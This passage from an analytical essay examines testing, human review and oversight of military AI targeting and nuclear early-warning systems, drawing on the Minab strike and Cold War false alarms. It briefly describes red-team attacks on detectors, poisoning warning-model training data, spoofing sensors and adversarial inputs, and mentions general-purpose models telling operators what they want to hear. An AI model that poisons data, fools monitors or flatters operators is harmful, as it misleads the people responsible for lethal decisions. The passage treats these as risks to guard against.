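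Reviewers can also spend more time on the doubtful cases. With 50 reviewers, for instance, 900 targets could get two checks of 8 minutes each and the other 100 could get two checks of 48 minutes. But someone has to choose those 100. If planners had chosen targets that the database listed as close to civilian buildings, they could easily have left out the Minab site, which the database listed as military. The age of the last verified image would have been a better guide, because a record can be old even if nobody suspects it is wrong.

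Software can shorten some of these steps. It can compare satellite images taken years apart. The Los Angeles Times reported that some targeting experts also want automatic checks against services such as Google Maps. These checks would have had a good chance of finding the school. But they would also give staff another reason to assume that a target without an alert is safe to strike. Commanders therefore need to know which checks the software ran on a target and which it couldn't.

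### Independence and the authority to refuse

Extra reviewers add much protection only if their errors are independent. If each of five reviewers has a 50% chance of missing an outdated record, all five will miss it about 3% of the time if their errors are independent, but could miss it as much as 50% of the time if they all trust the same database entry.

One way to make reviews more independent is to show one reviewer a current image without the database label and ask what the building is. This copies the useful feature of the aircraft experiments, in which people answered before they received advice. According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, the designs that work best against automation bias encourage people to think critically about the output and verify it independently, while simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Reviewing without the label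 takes longer, and an image alone may not show what happens inside a building, so this method would work best as one of the two checks, with the other reviewer free to use the full record.

Reviewers also need to see how old and how uncertain the information is. A symbol on a map looks the same whether somebody verified the site last week or in 2013. Maven could show the dates of the last image and the last human check beside each target, and separately mark any classification that rests on a single source. The cadets responded to the description of the adviser's testing, which suggests that trained people use this kind of information when they have it.

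If CNN's sources are right, commanders in February had warnings about the age of the intelligence and bypassed them. A warning that anyone can dismiss with a click offers little protection when commanders are working to a deadline. A stronger rule would block a target with an expired record until someone re-verified it, with an exception only if a named commander gave a written reason. Some valid targets would escape during the delay. Military planners could set the expiry date by weighing the harm of losing those targets against the harm of hitting the wrong building, as they would when setting an alarm threshold.

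Commanders can request "target vetting", which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is currently optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it's unclear whether it requested this check. Reviewers further down the chain also need the authority to reject a target themselves, and some assurance that doing so won't damage their careers. Otherwise, when a commander wants 1,000 targets by morning, a reviewer with doubts has good reason to keep quiet.

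Finally, someone has to log disagreements where the next reviewer will see them. In 2019 the analyst wrote a note disputing the official record, but it had no effect because it was in the wrong system. A useful log would attach each objection to the target's record, along with the reason for it, who resolved it and what evidence they used.

A log also shows how often reviewers reject targets, but a low rate is hard to interpret by itself. If they reject 6 of 1,000, the list may be very good or the reviews may be careless. An armed force could find out by planting records it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. It would have to remove the planted records before they reached anyone who could order an attack. Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, or 75%. If they are equally good at finding real errors, the 6 targets they rejected are about three quarters of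 the wrong ones, and about 2 more are still on the list. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be between about 50% and 90%. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of real errors like the one at Minab, because nobody designed those to be found.

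## Testing and approving a system, and monitoring it in use

An armed force needs to know how many errors to expect from a system before reviewers start using it, because even reviewers who catch three quarters of the errors will miss the rest. An accuracy test can estimate this only for cases like the ones tested, and wars often happen in places and against enemies that the test didn't include.

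### Testing for a new place, season or enemy

Distribution shift is a difference between training conditions and conditions of use that makes a model less accurate. Sometimes the inputs change, as when Maven's models were moved from dusty Afghan ground to Philippine jungle. The meaning of a behavior can also change. If a phone network starts failing and civilians swap SIM cards to get a signal, a model that treats swapping as suspicious will flag them.

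The base rate can also change. If the number of tiles holding a vehicle fell from 50 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, the precision of the hypothetical detector from earlier would fall from 67% to 16%.

The usual way of testing a model hides these problems. Developers shuffle all their images, train the model on 80% and test it on the remaining 20%. Every region, and often the same individual truck, then appears in both sets, so the test measures accuracy in places the model was trained on.

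In a harder test, developers train the model on all regions but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each region. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Images used for the test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Random 20% from all regions | 90% |
| All desert images | 84% |
| All farmland images | 80% |
| All city images | 66% |
| All forest images | 45% |

A commander taking this detector to a mountain range should expect results near the lower four figures, which average 69%. The spread also matters, because the mountains might be more like the forest than the desert.

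Testers can do the same with seasons by training on spring, summer and autumn and testing on winter. They can also save for testing every vehicle belonging to one army, every attack by one armed group, or every image with a certain kind of camouflage. For a forecasting model, they should train on records from before a certain date and test on later ones.

This still can't show how well a model will perform on something nobody has photographed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order on AI in national security, defines reliability as performing without failure under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. A random split provides evidence only of reliability, while leaving out whole regions provides some evidence of robustness, but only for the kinds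 of change the testers thought of.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system makes an error in a share p of cases. The probability that it gets through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can work out how high p would have to be for a clean run to happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system makes no errors in n tests, testers can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 3/n. With a higher error rate, the chance of seeing no errors would be less than 5%.

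| Trials without an error | Error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single error makes the claim much weaker. With one error in 30,000 trials, testers can only claim an error rate below about 1 in 6,300. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 despite one error, they would need about 47,000 trials.

The trials also have to be independent, and 30,000 frames of video usually aren't. At 30 frames a second, they last less than 17 minutes. A common correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per scene and ρ measures how alike the results within a scene are, from 0 to 1. If 30,000 images come from 300 scenes of 100 images each and ρ is 0.5, they count as roughly 600 independent trials. A test with no errors would then show an error rate below 0.5%, which is 50 times the claimed limit of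 1 in 10,000.

The same arithmetic applies to regions. A detector tested in five held-out regions has had only five trials of how it copes with a new region, however many images each region contains. If it passes in all five, it could still fail in up to 45% of new regions. This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/n is inaccurate for so few trials.

For rare events, the main problem is a shortage of real cases. A million images of empty ground can show that a detector seldom raises false alarms, but not how many launchers it misses. If only 20 real cases exist and the detector finds them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

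Even false alarms are hard to rule out when a system runs all the time. A system that makes a judgement every minute and is wrong once in 10,000 judgements will raise a false alarm about once a week. To show with 95% confidence that a warning system averages less than one false alarm in ten years, testers would have to watch it for about 30 years without a false alarm. No one will run a test that long, so any such claim has to depend on simulation or on an argument about how the system works.

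Strictly speaking, a retrained model is a different model, so the count of test results starts again from zero. Rerunning an old test set takes little effort and will show whether the model has lost an ability it had. But developers who see the results repeatedly will start to adjust the model to that test, so the testers should keep a second set that the developers never see.

### Testing people and software together

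Separate accuracy figures for the software and its users aren't enough to predict how well they will do together. In the 2024 American tests, Maven found about 60% of objects and human analysts about 84%, assuming the figures are recall. If Maven and the analysts miss objects independently, analysts who search the whole image and also check Maven's detections could find up to 94%. Under the same assumption, analysts who look only at objects Maven has marked would find about 50%, much less than analysts working alone.

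So testers need to test the analysts and the software together. They could divide analysts at random into a group with the software and a group without it, give both groups the same images and deadline, and score their final decisions. Some cases should contain planted software errors, including missed targets, because analysts may stop looking for targets the software hasn't marked. The deadline should match what the analysts will face in war, since people who have 30 minutes per target in a test may perform differently when they have five.

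Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", since the person pressing it may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask what happens when a system fails in the place where it will operate, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards (Oliverio, 2026).

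### Simulated attackers

The 3/n rule assumes that cases turn up by chance, but an enemy searches for a case the system gets wrong and then uses it repeatedly. A detector could pass 30,000 random trials and still miss every launcher under a particular kind of net, so testers also need a red team to look for such cases.

A red team's report should state what the attackers knew, which parts of the system they could access and how long they took, so that a commander can judge whether the enemy could do the same. For example, it might say that the team, with a captured copy of the model and two weeks' work, hid a truck from the detector on 6 of 20 flights. A failure to fool the detector means little if the team had two days and no copy of the model. The team should also attack the databases and the threshold setting, since an intruder may find those easier to attack than the model.

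Red teams cost money and produce bad news, so they are easy to cut. Congress has barred the defense secretary from eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

### What to watch after approval

A drift alarm warns the owner that conditions no longer resemble those in the test. The simplest kind counts the system's outputs. In testing, the invented detector flagged 60 of 1,000 tiles. If it examines 1,000 tiles a day in similar conditions, the count should vary by chance but stay between about 38 and 82 on nearly every day. A count of 95 might mean fog, decoys, a changed threshold or a real enemy column, so someone has to investigate the cause.

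Counting outputs won't catch every failure. If the detector misses more vehicles but also raises more false alarms, the total can stay near 60. The owner therefore needs people to label a random sample of tiles, including ones where the detector found nothing.

Suppose they label 200 tiles a week, which would contain about ten vehicles at a base rate of 5%. The owner investigates whenever the detector finds five or fewer of the ten. If recall is still 80%, this will cause a needless investigation about one week in 30. If recall has dropped to 50%, each week's results will have about a 62% chance of prompting an investigation, so the owner will probably learn of the drop within two or three weeks.

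This works much less well for rare targets. With one vehicle in 1,000 tiles, it would take about 50 weeks to collect ten. An army could get more cases by driving its own vehicles through the area and checking whether the detector finds them, although the enemy's vehicles may look different and will probably be better hidden.

When something goes wrong, the quickest remedy is often rollback, which means returning to the last version that passed its tests. The owner has to keep that version, along with its threshold and settings, and practise switching to it. Rollback doesn't remove the mistakes the faulty version has already put into other databases. If each detection is labelled with the model version that made it, staff can find those records and check them again. Otherwise a false detection could stay in a database for years after the software is withdrawn, much as the old classification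 of the school in Minab stayed in place despite the evidence against it.

The owner should also write down in advance when to withdraw the system, because a commander mid-campaign will find reasons to keep it. Sensible conditions include recall below an agreed level, use outside the tested region, signs of tampering, missing logs, and so many targets that reviewers have less than the minimum time for each. After a serious error, the force could suspend the system for that type of target until it knows the cause. Someone whose performance doesn't depend on the number of targets should decide whether to withdraw or suspend the system.

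Withdrawing the software is only realistic if people can still do the job without it. A US Senate committee seems to share this worry, as its draft defence bill would order the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the retention of essential skills (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

### CSET's questions as a checklist

CSET groups what a commander should ask about a decision-support system under scope, data and how people use the system. The table rewords CSET's concerns as questions, and the last column lists evidence of the kinds described above.

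| Area | Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the system have a defined job, and do its users know what it is? | A list of approved tasks, places and target types |
| Scope | Do conditions of use resemble the training data? | Results for held-out regions, seasons and enemies |
| Scope | Does it predict physical events or human choices? | Separate accuracy figures for each |
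| Data | Are there enough real cases to support its conclusions? | The number of independent real cases, without synthetic ones |
| Data | Could sensor coverage, deception or social media have skewed the data? | A bias audit and a record of where the data came from |
| Human use | How well do people and software perform together? | A test of the team under wartime deadlines |
| Human use | Could stress or habit make staff rely on it too much? | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
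| Human use | Does a language model explain the results? | A comparison of its explanations with the original sources |

CSET also recommends that commanders authorise a system for a particular time, place and context, and that units using one be recertified regularly. Operators involved in lethal missions would have to pass an exam. Each unit would have a "responsible AI officer" who records flaws and user mistakes, as armed forces already do for accidents.

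These are good ideas, but they come from a think tank, and commanders don't have to follow them unless national rules require it. The best-known American rule doesn't cover decision-support systems.

### Directive 3000.09 and the gap beside it

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive's latest published text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

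Many of its requirements would be useful for decision support too. Weapons must go through realistic tests against enemies who adapt, and further tests after changes. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. For the second approval, the officials must verify that monitoring can identify changes in the environment, the data inputs and how the weapon is used. The deputy secretary can waive this senior review in cases of urgent military need.

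The directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems". Maven is presumably exempt, because it proposes targets but doesn't fire at them. Yet the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that uses autonomy to point out potential targets to an operator. The same detection model would therefore have to meet the directive's testing standards if it were part of an armed drone, but not if it ran on a computer at headquarters.

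Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that this gap is dangerous. The usual justification for leaving these systems out is that a person still makes the decision. They reply that the software shapes that decision beforehand by selecting and ordering the targets the person sees, and that its recommendations are difficult to check under time pressure.

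They want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that a named person is accountable for each attack involving AI-generated targets, operators review each target carefully at every stage, and lawyers review the software as a "means or method of warfare". They also recommend more research, purchasing standards and training. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon about harm from the targeting recommendations of decision-support systems (Gallego (2026)).

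The memo is strongest on human oversight, since the Minab strike shows how a formal approval can fail to catch an error. Its list of technical failures is less relevant to a vehicle detector, because many of them, such as producing answers that match what operators want to hear, come from experiments with advanced general-purpose models. The review requirement could also create a great deal of work for a force with 1,000 targets a day, because each extra stage means checking every target again.

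There is a reasonable case against extending the directive. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill someone immediately, while one by a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it. Decision support is also used in planning, target development and assessment, where rules about stopping an attack would often not apply. Blanchard and Bruun were discussing international talks, however. They think states could justify including decision support in the talks on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process or taking no specific approach.

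Extending the directive might achieve less than its supporters hope. A system that leaves target selection to an operator would probably count as semi-autonomous, which would exempt it from the senior review. A rule for AI also wouldn't have covered the outdated database entry behind the Minab strike. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours tighter definitions over a wholesale rewrite, but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system.

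I think the gap is real, but a separate rule would probably fill it better. The rule could apply to any system that nominates targets, whether or not it uses AI, and require tests on held-out data, team tests, monitoring and an expiry date for old records. Logistics forecasts and staffing tools wouldn't need to meet these requirements.

The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons may move. Revised but unpublished US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If those actions included attacks, such a system would meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

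The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. Oliverio's report of 16 September still cited the 2023 text, and no newer version is known.

### The push for speed

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, issued an AI strategy that calls for eliminating "blockers" in areas including data sharing, hiring, and test and evaluation. The strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. It also calls for giving the forces the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

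A serious argument for the strategy is that field use provides data that no laboratory has, and developers who get feedback within days can correct a distribution shift before it does much harm. Maven's overnight retraining in Ukraine is a good example. Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley told a House subcommittee in May that the strategy draws on "seven years of hard-won lessons from Project Maven" (Stanley (2026)).

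But quick feedback only helps when users can see the errors. An operator will notice a cloud labelled as a school bus but may never learn about a launcher the software missed. The strategy also bases future funding mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". Heavy use doesn't show that a system is accurate, because people who trust software too much will also use it a lot.

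The 30-day target also leaves little time for testing. Running 30,000 trials in 30 days means 1,000 a day, which is easy with labelled images but impossible in most field exercises. The target was meant for general-purpose models, but Maven now contains one.

The office that would check the results, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is shrinking. It oversees realistic testing of major weapons independently of the people who buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 46, about half its previous size. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, Liang reports.

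Other policies support more testing. The June memorandum told officials to submit standard testing methods for review within 120 days and calls for an AI test range if money is available. The defence act for fiscal 2026 includes a framework for assessing AI models, according to LawAI, an institute that studies AI law. The act also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under the directive, as AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* records.

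In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft bill for fiscal 2027 that would write the directive's review process into law, set testing criteria and create a repository of failures and near misses. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements not set by law, so it could not waive these. The House Armed Services Committee's version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, but Liang describes the House bill as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon, and considers final passage of the Senate provisions uncertain.

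### Britain's rules and the legal review of weapons

Britain has taken a broader approach. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout defence, including decision support, so it covers a targeting tool whether or not the tool counts as a weapon. It requires teams to assess and manage risks over a system's whole life, and it makes designated senior officers responsible for this. JSP 936 is internal policy, not law, and outsiders would need published test results to tell how strictly the ministry follows it.

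Under international law, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I separately requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Britain is a member, and although the United States isn't, its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of the weapons the directive covers.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to settle whether decision-support software counts as a means or method of warfare. If it does, lawyers will need the testers' figures, because they can't judge whether a system distinguishes soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it confuses the two. They will also need to review the system again after a major retraining, because the earlier figures describe the old model.

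Under recent American policy on counter-drone systems, the amount of review can depend on whether a system is classified as a weapon. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports a September 2026 order to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. Officials must also reuse another service's test results when commanders face the same threat. This avoids duplicate testing, but a result from a desert base may not hold at a port, even if the drones are identical.

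### Talks at the United Nations

In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States and Israel, whose targeting software is the best documented, voted against it, as did Russia, North Korea and Burundi. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

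The resolution arranged informal exchanges in Geneva, where states could discuss opportunities, risks, proposed norms and next steps, but it doesn't set testing standards. Such talks can't bind anyone, and they have produced no known agreement.

ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. UNIDIR is also developing voluntary guidelines for industry, on the grounds that companies' design decisions determine whether a system is reliable and predictable. The forum belongs to a new UNIDIR centre that has received money from all five major nuclear powers, including the US and Russia, which both opposed the Assembly's resolution on military AI.

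## Nuclear warning and the decision to use nuclear weapons

A leader who receives a warning of nuclear attack has minutes to judge a prediction that nobody has tested on a real attack. The warning comes through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. Narrow AI already does some of this work. Problems that make a vehicle detector hard to trust, such as rare targets and unrepresentative test data, are much worse in nuclear warning, where a false alarm could lead to millions of deaths.

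### From sensor to head of state

In the United States, the warning starts with satellites whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, usually within about a minute of launch. Ground radars can track the missile once it rises above their horizon. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado, compare the satellite and radar data and judge whether the warning is genuine. They want agreement between sensors that work on different physical principles, because something that causes a false alarm in an infrared sensor probably won't cause one in a radar.

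If the officers can't dismiss the warning, they bring senior commanders and eventually the president into a conference call. The president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, chooses a prepared option and confirms their identity with a code. The order then goes to the crews of missile silos, submarines and bombers.

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast could take less than 15. Detecting the launch, assessing it and sending the order use up much of that time, so the president might have ten minutes or less to decide. This deadline matters only if the president wants to launch the silo-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, because American submarines at sea could retaliate later.

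Outsiders know less about other countries. According to research cited in Saalman's SIPRI survey, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), China's Central Military Commission would most likely send the order straight to the launch units. In India, only a council chaired by the prime minister can authorise a launch. Both countries say they won't use nuclear weapons first, which should give them less reason to decide before a warhead lands, though China is thought to be building early-warning radars and satellites.

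### What AI does now and what it might do

Most of the AI in NC3 is narrow, and some of it is old. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), Mishra and Reiner explain that early-warning systems use rules to identify a missile launch and its path, then pass the result to people for validation. Planners have historically preferred systems that always give the same output for the same input, because engineers can trace how these systems reached a result.

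NORAD's newer Pathfinder software combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. That data used to be held in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner also describe models that predict equipment failures, so that crews can repair a part before it breaks. There are no public figures on how often any of this software is wrong.

US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, wants to go further. In its 2025 statement to Congress, it called for AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and spoke of bridging the gap towards adopting machine learning in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that a gap remained. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review had not mentioned AI.

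| Task | Use of narrow AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting launches | Rules that identify a launch and estimate its path | Documented |
| Combining sensor data | NORAD's Pathfinder | Documented |
| Maintenance | Predicting which equipment will fail | Documented in general terms |
| Planning and analysis | Sorting intelligence and preparing options | Sought by US Strategic Command |
| Ordering a launch | Automatic response to an attack | Proposed by outside writers, contrary to stated US policy |

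The table separates documented uses of AI from proposed ones more sharply than the evidence allows. Saalman had to rely heavily on technical, media and industry reports, and even for the United States she lists areas where AI "may have been" integrated. The reports link AI to situational awareness in China's radars and early-warning aircraft, and to the manufacture of nuclear-capable missiles in India, where officials rarely discuss AI and nuclear weapons together.

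### RYAN

RYAN, a Soviet intelligence programme of the 1980s, is the best-known attempt to predict a nuclear attack before any missile is launched. In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began looking for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a surprise strike. The name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

Moscow gave its officers abroad lists of signs to watch for, including blood drives and the number of lit windows at defence ministries at night. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later explained that officers reported these signs because Moscow had asked for them, not because they believed an attack was coming. The reports alarmed Moscow, which asked for more. Drones that search wherever earlier drones recorded incidents create a similar loop, but the officers also had a career incentive to report what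 Moscow asked for.

The KGB had a computer model that measured Soviet strength against that of the United States, which was always set at 100. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described the model in a 1990 review of the Soviet "war scare", which the US government declassified in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, based on what Soviet analysts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. Soviet leaders reportedly felt safe with a score of at least 60, but by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

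That fall may have accurately reflected a weakening economy, but the leaders wanted to know whether the United States intended to attack, and the score was only a proxy for that. It relied on the assumption that an enemy with a large enough advantage would strike. The developers had no past nuclear attacks they could use to correct this assumption, and more reports from officers counting lit windows couldn't correct it either.

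The board concluded that the United States may have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger" in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were, and Simon Miles argues that they didn't expect an imminent attack. There is no public evidence that the model's score caused any particular military decision, so RYAN is better evidence of how such a model can go wrong than of how much influence it would have.

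### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, simulated attack data meant for tests and training got into NORAD's live warning system, and its screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar operators, whose own data showed no attack, and ended the alert within minutes.

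On 3 June 1980, displays at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors showed no attack, and the displays at other command centres didn't match. The false warning recurred three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a cheap computer chip in the communications equipment. The equipment constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

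On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the Americans wouldn't start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar showed no missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of missile engines.

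None of these systems was trained on data, but a machine-learning model could fail in the same ways. In 1979 the system received false data, in 1980 a message was corrupted, and in 1983 the designers hadn't allowed for a particular arrangement of sun, cloud and satellite. The 1983 software followed fixed rules and still raised a false alarm, so a system can be wrong even when people can trace how it reached its conclusion. Each time, people found the error partly by checking the alarm against a source that didn't have the same fault.

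### What an alarm is worth

The value of that second source is easy to calculate. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm a year, the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and the system would detect 99% of attacks. All these numbers are invented. On average there are 0.00099 correct alarms a year and one false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm means an attack is

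$$\frac{0.00099}{0.00099 + 1} \approx 0.1\%$$

A second sensor might also detect 99% of attacks. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it might wrongly confirm only one in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms. The two would then raise a joint false alarm once a century, and the probability that a joint alarm means an attack would rise to about 9%. But if the same flawed model interprets the data from both sensors, the second might wrongly confirm half of the first's false alarms. Joint false alarms would then occur every two years, and the probability that a joint alarm means an attack would be only about 0.2%.

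The last column of the table uses the same sensors during a week in which the real chance of attack is 1 in 100.

| | Joint or single false alarms | An alarm means attack, ordinary year | An alarm means attack, crisis week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 a year | 0.1% | 34% |
| Two independent sensors | 1 in 100 years | 9% | 98% |
| Two sensors, one flawed model | 1 in 2 years | 0.2% | 50% |

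In a crisis, an alarm from a second independent sensor raises the probability that an attack is real from about a third to near certainty, but an alarm from a second sensor that relies on the same model raises it only to about half. The number of sensors is therefore a poor guide to how much to trust an alarm. If a single model interprets all the data, a system with 300 sensors could provide little more independent evidence than a system with one. The officers receiving the alarm might not know this, because their screens would show detections from both a satellite and a radar.

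### Learning from attacks that never happened

Satellites have observed many missile tests and space launches, such as China's July 2026 missile test in the Pacific (mentioned in Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). Developers could use this data to train a model to recognize a rocket's exhaust from space. But there has never been a nuclear missile attack, so a model meant to distinguish an attack from a test, a malfunction or a reflection has no real examples of an attack to learn from.

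Developers can simulate as many missile attacks as they want, but the results have the same limits as other synthetic data. They can model the heat of a missile's engine and its path from known physical laws, but they have to guess how many missiles an enemy would launch, from where, at what targets, and whether it would jam the radars first.

Petrov's reasoning shows why these guesses matter. He assumed that a real attack would be massive. Designers who agreed with him would simulate attacks with hundreds of missiles, and the resulting model would probably give an alarm showing five missiles a low score. That would have been right in 1983, but the model could also miss a real five-missile attack. A small attack is less remote now, since a senior Pentagon official said in August 2026 that the United States would focus on "limited options" for managing escalation, according to Perry World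 House. A Russian or Chinese designer who took this seriously would add small attacks to the simulation, which would make a false alarm like Petrov's harder to dismiss.

Real false alarms are too rare to measure how often a second sensor would wrongly confirm one. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 false alarms from the first sensor, none of them confirmed by the second. At one false alarm a year, that would take 300 years. Engineers instead have to argue from how the sensors work, which is much more convincing for two simple, separate systems than for one large model that combines them.

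### Biased warning

Unlike a missile sensor, a model like RYAN affects what leaders believe before an alarm arrives, and its errors can be just as dangerous. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 per year, it is about 1 in 52,000 in any given week. If a biased intelligence model persuades leaders that the chance this week is 1 in 100, they will misjudge an alarm even if the sensors work properly. After an alarm from one sensor, they will think an attack is 34% likely when the correct figure is 0.1%. If two independent sensors agree, leaders will be 98% sure when they should be 9% sure.

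Leaders should take a real crisis into account, because an attack is more likely during one. However, nobody can check whether the model's estimate of that likelihood is calibrated. A rain forecast can be tested within a day, but if a model gives a 1% chance of nuclear attack and none comes, that outcome is consistent with almost any other forecast.

### Intrusion and spoofing

The 1979 alarm shows what an intruder could do by getting realistic false data into a warning system, even without understanding the AI. If a model learns from data, an intruder could also poison its training data so that it treats some real launches as harmless, or harmless events as launches.

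Spoofing the sensors directly would be harder. An enemy would need a convincing heat source to fool an infrared satellite, and false echoes at the right place and time to fool a radar. Adding commercial feeds and other outside data may give an enemy easier ways into the system. An attack on software that combines all the data could also corrupt every source at once, which has the same effect as the shared model in the table.

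An intrusion can increase the danger even if the intruder changes nothing. A government that finds foreign hackers in its warning network can't easily tell whether they are spying or preparing to blind it before an attack. In a crisis, it might assume they are preparing for an attack.

### Conventional systems that threaten nuclear forces

AI could also make nuclear war more likely without being part of NC3. China and Russia keep some of their nuclear missiles on mobile launchers, which survive mainly because an enemy can't find them. A system that finds vehicles in satellite images could make these launchers easier to find, even if its developers built it for conventional war.

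Saalman summarises a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which argues that American work on tracking mobile launchers has increased Chinese and Russian fears of losing the ability to retaliate. The report argues that the technology doesn't have to find every launcher, because weakening confidence in retaliation is enough. Countries could then feel pressure to launch first or to field unsafe AI systems in a race to keep up.

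Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers. If an enemy could find 60% of them at one time and destroyed each one it found, 40 would survive. At 90%, 10 would survive, and at 98%, two would. Public evidence suggests that the technology is not yet as capable as people fear. Maven reportedly achieved roughly 60% in American tests published in 2024, far below 98%, and those tests didn't involve nuclear launchers whose crews were hiding. Finding a launcher in an image is also easier than tracking it until a weapon arrives.

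That may not reassure the owner of the launchers, who can't measure the enemy's real detection rate and has good reason to assume the worst. The Tsinghua paper suggests that defenders could attack the enemy's sensors, use deception or generate adversarial inputs to fool its models. It acknowledges that these steps could intensify the rivalry and lead to accidental escalation.

Missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, such as China's DF-26, make the problem worse. A conventional targeting system may correctly identify a vehicle as a missile launcher without identifying its warhead, so an attack meant for a conventional missile could destroy a nuclear one. Saalman notes that the United States applies "human control" to nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" to the use of force with conventional weapons, a distinction complicated by weapons that can be either.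 A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches does not cover the models used to identify targets for conventional attacks.

### Whether AI would make warning safer

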